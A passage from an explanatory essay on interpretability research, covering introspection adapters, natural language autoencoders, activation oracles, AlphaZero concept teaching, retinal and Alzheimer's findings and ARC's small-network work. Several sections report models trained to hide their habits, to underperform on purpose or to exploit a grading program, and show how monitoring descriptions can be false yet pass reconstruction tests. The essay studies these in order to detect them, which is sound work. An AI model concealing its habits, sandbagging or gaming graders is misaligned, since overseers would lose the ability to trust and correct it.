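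Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well as it did, so this isn't privileged access in the strict sense. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. A model may also be able to predict the effect of removing a hint more easily by working out how it would answer without one. That would be useful to anyone who wants accurate reports, but it wouldn't require the model to examine how it reached its original answer.

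Some evidence suggests that training can draw on the model's own workings. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was meant to explain. This happened only while the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour.

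A model may need very little training to give simple descriptions. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues left a model's weights unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which adjusts a concept's activation pattern before the model describes it. For a pattern of 4,096 numbers, the adapter has 4,097 parameters. This was enough for the model to label its own concepts reliably.

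### Reporting habits stored in the weights

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report lasting habits. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of the same model, giving each a known habit. One copy played down fire risks, for example, while another always chose the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its habit when asked. In further training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

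They tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Other researchers had trained these models not to admit to their habits. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, so all three rates are higher than they would be with a single guess. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their habit at least once.

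The adapter seems mostly to bring out an ability the models already have. In a smaller model, adding a steering vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It often makes a model claim habits that it lacks but that other models had in training. Two of the test models deliberately performed below their ability, and with the adapter they reported something like this in 33.0% of their answers. Models that did nothing of the kind reported it in 15.8% of theirs, so a single such report is weak evidence.

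The adapter can also help a model report its habits without the reason for them. One model had learned dozens of odd habits because it believed they would earn high scores from the program that graded its answers. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but even with the adapter it never mentioned the scores.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All these methods depend on researchers knowing some of the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a *reconstructor*. It works as follows:

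1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, but not h or the original text, and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. The training program measures the squared error |h − ĥ|² and adjusts both models to reduce it.

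The reconstructor produces numbers, so the program can work out how a small change in each of its weights would affect the error. That doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it produces words. Instead, the program has the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same activation, then makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller errors. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward.

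Fresh copies of the target write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read pieces of text, without access to the activations, and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

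The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (2, 0) and (0, 2), with average (1, 1). The squared distance from each activation to the average is 1² + 1² = 2. If the reconstructor produces (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), each squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The real NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after their head start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

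### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A good score doesn't show that the target uses what the description mentions. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to Claude's own activation at the line break. About half the time, Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house", such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were garbled.

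Adding the idea of a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not Claude had planned its rhyme. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Claude's activation and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something that Claude used to choose its answer. However, Claude's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

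Anthropic has used NLAs to examine models before releasing them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, where someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A researcher using an activation oracle would have had to think to ask about Russian.

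NLAs can also help find a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI investigator had to work out why a model behaved oddly, without seeing the data that caused the behavior. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

Perhaps the clearest example of an NLA putting tacit knowledge into words comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age of bloggers and the period in which books were written, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations evidently contained clues from the text that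 it couldn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so there was less for an NLA to add.

### Right theme, wrong details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target has just processed. For a text about Korean historical records, one description gave the theme correctly but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check anything important by another method.

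Anyone with the original text can catch this kind of mistake. Claims about the target's reasoning, such as the claim that it suspects it is being tested, are much harder to check, and there is no reason to assume they are more accurate.

More training doesn't necessarily help. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout the training of Anthropic's NLAs. In experiments by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about some things, such as a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving.

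The most worrying result comes from a mid-2026 experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and began training another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible. By the end of training, the second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, with an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70. But only 0.7% of the claims in its descriptions were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the first. Even the first NLA had got worse, down from 21% after the initial stage of training.

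These were weak NLAs, trained on a fifth of the text that Anthropic used for the same model. For the NLA that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than either small NLA's, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that the descriptions are more accurate.

### Why a false description can pass the test

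Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Berlin" for every activation about Paris and "Paris" for every activation about Berlin. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to swap them back, and could rebuild every activation perfectly even though every description was false. The reconstructor only needs different activations to get different descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, therefore argue that the reconstruction test shows whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is correct.

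A complete swap is unlikely, because both models start with the usual meanings of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But a description may identify an activation through a few correct words and get everything else wrong. In the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, even the deliberately implausible summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may have been enough to rebuild most of the activation. False details could also help reconstruction if they varied systematically with the text.

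The same researchers showed that training does remove a sentence repeated in every description. They gave every summary in the head start an extra sentence about the need to destroy Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but further training eliminated it within 100 steps. A detail, even a false one, can help to tell one activation from another only if it varies between descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single false claim in a description of an activation barely affects how well the activation can be identified or rebuilt from it. A model given a description picked the matching activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when one claim in the description was made false. The false claim increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with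 23.86 degrees for the description of a different activation. The false claim moved the rebuilt activation, but mostly in directions that left it about as far from the real one as before. Training to reduce the distance between the two therefore does almost nothing to make the verbalizer correct the claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to use as a test of individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that researchers should judge each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, because a description that is good overall can still contain false claims.

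One remedy is to reward true claims as well as good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude compare the descriptions with the text and with likely continuations of it. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but partly by becoming vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean language event, apparently at Cornell. An ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago, while one supervised throughout training called it an academic event in a "likely university setting". Supervising only a short final stage of training made the claims more accurate with much less of this vagueness. The supervision still rewarded only claims that Claude could check against text, so it did not directly reward accuracy about the target's reasoning.

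Lek and colleagues changed the test so that descriptions had to help distinguish whole ranges of possible activations, even ranges with the same average, rather than just lead to one good reconstruction. In three families of models, this slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

### Confident oracles with blind spots

Activation oracles are trained on correct answers, but they also guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether the confidence of four oracles indicated when they were right. Each oracle played the secret word game 6,000 times, with 20 possible words. When they answered freely, the oracles named the right word between 22% and 43% of the time.

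Asking an oracle to rate its confidence was useless. The one for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, although it was right in only 22% of trials. Another gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the oracle gave the same answer worked better. In one pair of trials, an oracle rated its confidence at 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, but its repeated answers agreed with the right one 75% of the time and with the wrong one only 10% of the time.

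The researchers also gave the oracles the list of 20 words and measured which one each oracle ranked most likely. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. When the oracles could answer freely, most of their wrong answers had been words such as "secret" and "password", which aren't on the list. Recognition tests also revealed more knowledge than open questions did in the experiments on hidden grammars. But someone looking for an unknown goal in a model has no list of possible answers to provide.

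In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model it will examine can make it worse at reading that model, although one would expect it to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained an oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

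A probe could still find the secret word in the oracles' activations, even though the oracles failed to report it. Undoing their training in a group of middle layers made the word more likely to appear in their answers again. One possible explanation is that the word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracles trained on. Like the sentence about Carthage, the trace then couldn't help them tell examples apart, so they may have learned to disregard it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one kind of model and five words, but their result means that an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent from the activations the oracle reads.

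### One activation at a time

An NLA describes what a single activation contains, at one token and usually in one layer. What it finds can depend on the layer. Bazzani and Mossing found that some secret words were easier to recover from early layers than from the layer their NLA was trained on, so they built a version that reads 28 layers at once. Covering many tokens is hard because each description takes a lot of computation. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, even though it did not start from scratch.

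Knowing what an activation contains is also different from knowing why the model gave its answer. An NLA can't show how information from different layers combines, or what procedure the model follows. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study that tested several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The methods were no better than using the conversation alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

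In Chalmers's terms, most verbalizers describe occurrent attitudes and miss the dispositional ones held in the weights. While a model reads a recipe, its activations probably contain nothing about the Eiffel Tower, so even a perfect description of them would leave out what the model knows about it. Introspection adapters do reveal some of what is in the weights, but only the habits that a model reports when asked. To find the rest with a verbalizer, researchers would need inputs that bring each piece of knowledge into the activations, and they can't list those inputs without already knowing roughly what the model has learned.

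## Can people learn what only a machine knows?

A verbalizer has only the words it learned from people, so it may not help much with an idea that nobody has named. Such ideas might be found in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. It also rediscovered much of what people know about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activations of its network.

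Other concepts may have no human equivalent. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

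Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched two late layers of AlphaZero's network for ideas missing from human play, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

### Turning a plan into a list of numbers

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out many possible continuations. The search settles on one line of play and rates others lower. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the best line follows a plan, the concept behind the plan should be more strongly present in the network's activations along that line than along a worse one. They represented the concept as a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer, and had a program find

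the v with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ after every move

Here z⁺ is the layer's activations in the best line, and z⁻ is its activations at the same point in the worse line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as with the keys in the four-weight network.

Suppose the layer has three units and each line is two moves long:

| | Best line | Worse line |
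| --- | --- | --- |
| After move 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |

A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so we require the best line to score at least 1 higher. The list (0, 2, 1) works, with scores of 2 against 1 and then 3 against 2. So does (0.5, 0, 0), with 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2 against 1. The sizes of the numbers add up to 3 in the first list and 0.5 in the second, so the program picks the second. Keeping this total small tends to produce *sparse* lists, which are mostly zeros, and so leaves irrelevant units out of the concept. The problem is also *convex*, which means that if no small change improves a solution, no large change will either. A computer can therefore solve it reliably.

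The real layers had 16,384 units each. The researchers compared the best line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because they wanted ideas that it had learned late in training.

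### Two filters

Many of the resulting lists were useless, because they applied to only one position or represented something players already knew. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected other positions where the same v favoured AlphaZero's chosen line, and called these *prototypes*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of such positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

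Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less than those trained on prototypes. But the prototypes also made students better at random positions, so the prototypes taught more than one specific concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. From each collection they worked out a set of basic patterns, then rebuilt each v as closely as they could by combining these patterns:

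novelty = error with patterns from human games − error with patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play. In fact, the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

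### Four grandmasters

The researchers turned the prototypes into puzzles, with four puzzles per concept in each round. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that no other grandmaster received. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines of play for those puzzles, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

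| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, but this would happen one time in 16 even if study made no difference and each was equally likely to get better or worse. The results for individual concepts are somewhat stronger evidence. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation, but that standard error looks too small. If each concept counts once, changes that vary this much must give a standard error of at least 0.3.

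The study also had no control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second round wasn't easier by design. But after seeing a dozen or more surprising solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. A control group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts. The researchers made roughly this comparison for the student networks. The study therefore suggests that top players can learn to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, but it doesn't establish that they learned these particular concepts.

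The researchers taught the grandmasters entirely by example, without describing any concept or saying which puzzles belonged together. Their method doesn't produce descriptions, and they argue that any description would make a new concept sound like an old one, because words are already associated with familiar ideas.

One of the concepts shows how hard they are to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it to a square where a black pawn could attack it, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to give up a pawn near its own king to open up the position. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's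 weaknesses for long-term aims, but admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four to two out of four. Like Polanyi's medical students, who learned to read X-rays from a teacher who could only point, the grandmaster had to find the common idea unaided.

### Male and female eyes

In one case from medicine, researchers could put what a machine had learned into words. Eye doctors diagnose disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they had never learned to tell a patient's sex from them and didn't know that anyone could. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on nearly 1.8 million images, and it could distinguish male from female eyes with an AUROC of 0.97. This means that, given one male and one female eye, the network had a 97% chance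 of rating the male eye as more likely to be male, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUROC of 0.93, and their network correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from an outside source.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which features such networks use. They trained a network on only about 3,300 photographs. Its AUROC was 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from a Vancouver hospital. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its classifications highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also had a program alter photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female.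 The "male" versions gained tube-like structures that resembled thick vessels.

Such pictures are open to many interpretations, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes and measured each one in 100 new photographs. Nine of the differences were significant, and five of those were significant again in 400 more photographs. In male eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

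These differences are small. Male eyes averaged 351 vessel branches and female eyes 335, but individual eyes typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, someone who was shown one male and one female eye and guessed that the one with more branches was male would be right about 58% of the time.

The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The training took about 15 minutes, with a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after it, everyone chose the male eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% correct to 65.9%, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to chick sexing, where finding the cue was also harder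 than learning to use it.

Nobody took the test twice without the training, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating the test. Repetition is unlikely to explain most of it, because the tests gave no feedback and both groups started at about chance. It is less clear that people improved by using the five differences, since they might have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, where they did get feedback.

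Because people chose from pairs, their 66% is comparable to an AUROC of 0.66. They did about as well as the small network on the public photographs, but far worse than Poplin and colleagues' network. Measuring more features helps somewhat. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites an earlier study of young adults in which a combination of known features, such as the angles of the vessels, reached 0.779. Much of what the best networks use is still unexplained. Ipek Oruc, who led the training study, expects researchers to find more differences, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*.

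### A clue to Alzheimer's disease

A patient's sex is already in their records, so recognising it from a photograph has little medical use. A more useful discovery may have come from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Its training data included *methylation*, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, worked out what the classifier relies on.

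Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to matter most. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

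To check this, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades at all. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study:

| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
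| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests it wasn't just picking up general damage to the brain.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). The evidence for such a claim is still thin. With only 25 people in the test, the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so fragment length may not be the better guide. Goodfire also notes that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It was still testing the result in larger groups when it published the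 finding.

Other biological models have produced far more hypotheses than anyone has tested. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports 29,864 possible new relationships between biological processes, drawn from models of gene activity in single cells, as candidates for experiments. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) takes an approach that is easier to check. It extracts a working algorithm for analysing blood cell development from one of these models, then tests it on data not used in the extraction.

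### Who did the work, and how could anyone check it?

None of these models produced an explanation of what it had learned. Researchers with full access to the networks extracted most of that knowledge, but people still had to interpret it. In chess, the researchers left that to the grandmasters. Delavari and colleagues had to guess which properties of the vessels mattered. Goodfire's researchers could interpret their nine features because they already knew how to measure fragment length. If the features had tracked something without a name, the researchers might have had to teach it by example, as Schut and colleagues did.

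Only a small part of each model's knowledge reached people. The grandmasters went from matching AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles to matching it on 47%, but they saw only concepts that another network had found easy to learn. In the retinal study, people caught up with a weak network. In the Alzheimer's study, nobody learned a new skill, but the researchers gained the idea that fragment length is worth measuring.

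The medical findings are easier to check because the right answers come from outside the model. Records give each patient's sex, and doctors had diagnosed the people with Alzheimer's. But a true finding about patients may still describe the model poorly. Male eyes could have more vessel branches even if the network never used the branches. That wouldn't matter to an eye doctor, but it would to anyone who wants to know what the network had learned.

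The chess study scored grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves. A grandmaster who matches them may have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a different idea that leads to the same moves. Telling these apart would take puzzles where the two ideas lead to different moves. Researchers might be able to find such puzzles using the list of numbers that represents the concept, even if they can't say what the concept is.

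## What does a full account of a network cost?

The grandmasters and the eye doctors each learned a small part of a network's knowledge. A full account would explain what the network does with every input it might receive. To produce one, people have to spend hours interpreting the network, and computers have to run experiments on it. Some methods also need training examples with known answers, such as the several hundred models with planted habits used to train the introspection adapters. Designers can build networks that are easier to explain, but these may perform worse.

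In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed roughly three hours of work to trace one short prompt. At that rate, one person would need about a year and a half to trace a thousand prompts, and a popular chatbot receives more than a thousand new prompts every minute.

Programs can now do some of this work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes algorithms that find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour and guarantee that it agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs, not just the inputs tested. Somebody still has to work out what the part is doing. Language models can help a little, as Claude did when it read the printed weights of small networks.

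### A table with a billion lines

With unlimited computing time, researchers could skip the interpretation and record the network's output for every possible input in a table. A network that takes in 30 yes-or-no answers has 2³⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion. A computer can easily produce and store that table, but someone reading one line a second without a break would need 34 years to finish it. With 300 answers, the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lines, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

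A table also makes it hard to see any simple rule the network follows. Suppose the network outputs yes whenever at least 16 of the 30 answers are yes. That rule covers all billion cases in one sentence, but a reader might go through thousands of lines of the table without noticing it. A useful account has to be much shorter than the table, and the hard part is finding one.

### What counts as understanding?

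The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to find such accounts for some very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on simple tasks. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

By ARC's standard, an explanation of why a network performs well should let someone work out how well it performs by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on a sample of inputs and assuming the rest are similar. To pass ARC's practical test, this estimate must be, on average, at least as accurate as one from sampling with the same amount of computation.

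ARC illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose that of 1,000 numbers checked, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and uses the checked scores to correct only for those 1,000 numbers, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

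If the reason for expecting zero is bad, the estimate will be bad too. ARC believes there is always a better argument that would correct the estimate. ARC wants to avoid sampling because a network might behave well on every input anyone tries and dangerously on a few others.

### Ten weights, worked through

The smallest network that ARC explains in detail has 10 weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. Its two units carry their activations over from the first number to the second. If a unit's result is negative, the network replaces it with zero.

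ARC also made a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. If the numbers are 3 and 5, it works as follows:

1. It reads the 3. The first unit adds the input and gets 3. The second subtracts it and gets −3, which becomes 0.
2. It reads the 5. The first unit adds the 5, subtracts its own old activation and adds the other unit's, which gives 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. The second does the opposite and gets −2, which becomes 0.
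3. The first position's score is the first unit minus the second, or 2. The second position's score is the reverse, −2. The network chooses the first position, which held the 3.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights don't balance perfectly, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC could derive this figure from the weights. For inputs a and b, the gap between the two scores always has the form

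gap = pa − qb

where p and q are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four of the regions, ARC only had to check which of p and q was larger to see that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the close calls, where a and b are nearly equal. There p and q differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

On a graph of a against b, the network should change its answer along the line a = b. Because p and q are slightly different, it changes its answer along a line tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. These form two thin slivers, one on each side of the origin, and ARC draws its inputs so that every direction is equally likely. The error rate is therefore

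2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also has a stricter test for a *full* understanding, which counts the coincidences an explanation relies on. A fact that could just as easily have gone the other way, like a coin toss, is one bit. The explanation above relies on the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), on which of p and q is larger in four regions (4 bits), and on their being nearly equal in two regions (11 bits each), for a total of 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly had to get about that many bits right to find this network, so the explanation accounts for every coincidence.

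### Why 432 weights are too many

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs a network takes, so checking regions one at a time soon becomes impossible. For the 32-weight network, which takes three inputs and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network ARC studied closely has 16 units and 432 weights, takes ten inputs, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

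ARC did interpret some of the network's units. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Other units use these values to find the largest number when one position is left out, which helps with the task. If the numbers are 4, 9 and 7, leaving out the first or the third still gives 9, but leaving out the second gives 7, the second-largest.

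ARC could build a 22-unit network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But the trained network has only 16 units, and ARC couldn't match most of them to units in the handmade one. Most of the units ARC hadn't interpreted have many connections. ARC's descriptions of the others are approximate, and the errors matter more as the units become more complex.

Readers who took up ARC's challenge online found more of the pattern. One reader could closely predict the activations of four units from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network was always right when every input except the two largest was set to zero. This reader thought that the network records a position as an angle that turns with each step, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.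 Removing almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy, so an explanation could ignore very little. Neither description led to the accuracy estimate ARC had asked for. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk, ARC's vice president of research still presented the target as surprisingly difficult (Hilton, 2026).

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports good estimates for networks with over 300,000 weights, so size alone isn't the problem. But these networks were untrained, and their weights were still random. ARC's method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and estimates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. In some cases it was as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

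ARC's method works on random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve. Training creates specific departures from that curve, and the method can't yet identify which ones to follow. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, calls handling trained networks "remarkably hard". So what a network has learned seems to take the most work to explain.

### A large network with a short description

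Some trained networks do have short descriptions. The classic example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and to subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, as if on a clock with 113 hours. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. They found that it scores each possible answer c by adding up five waves:

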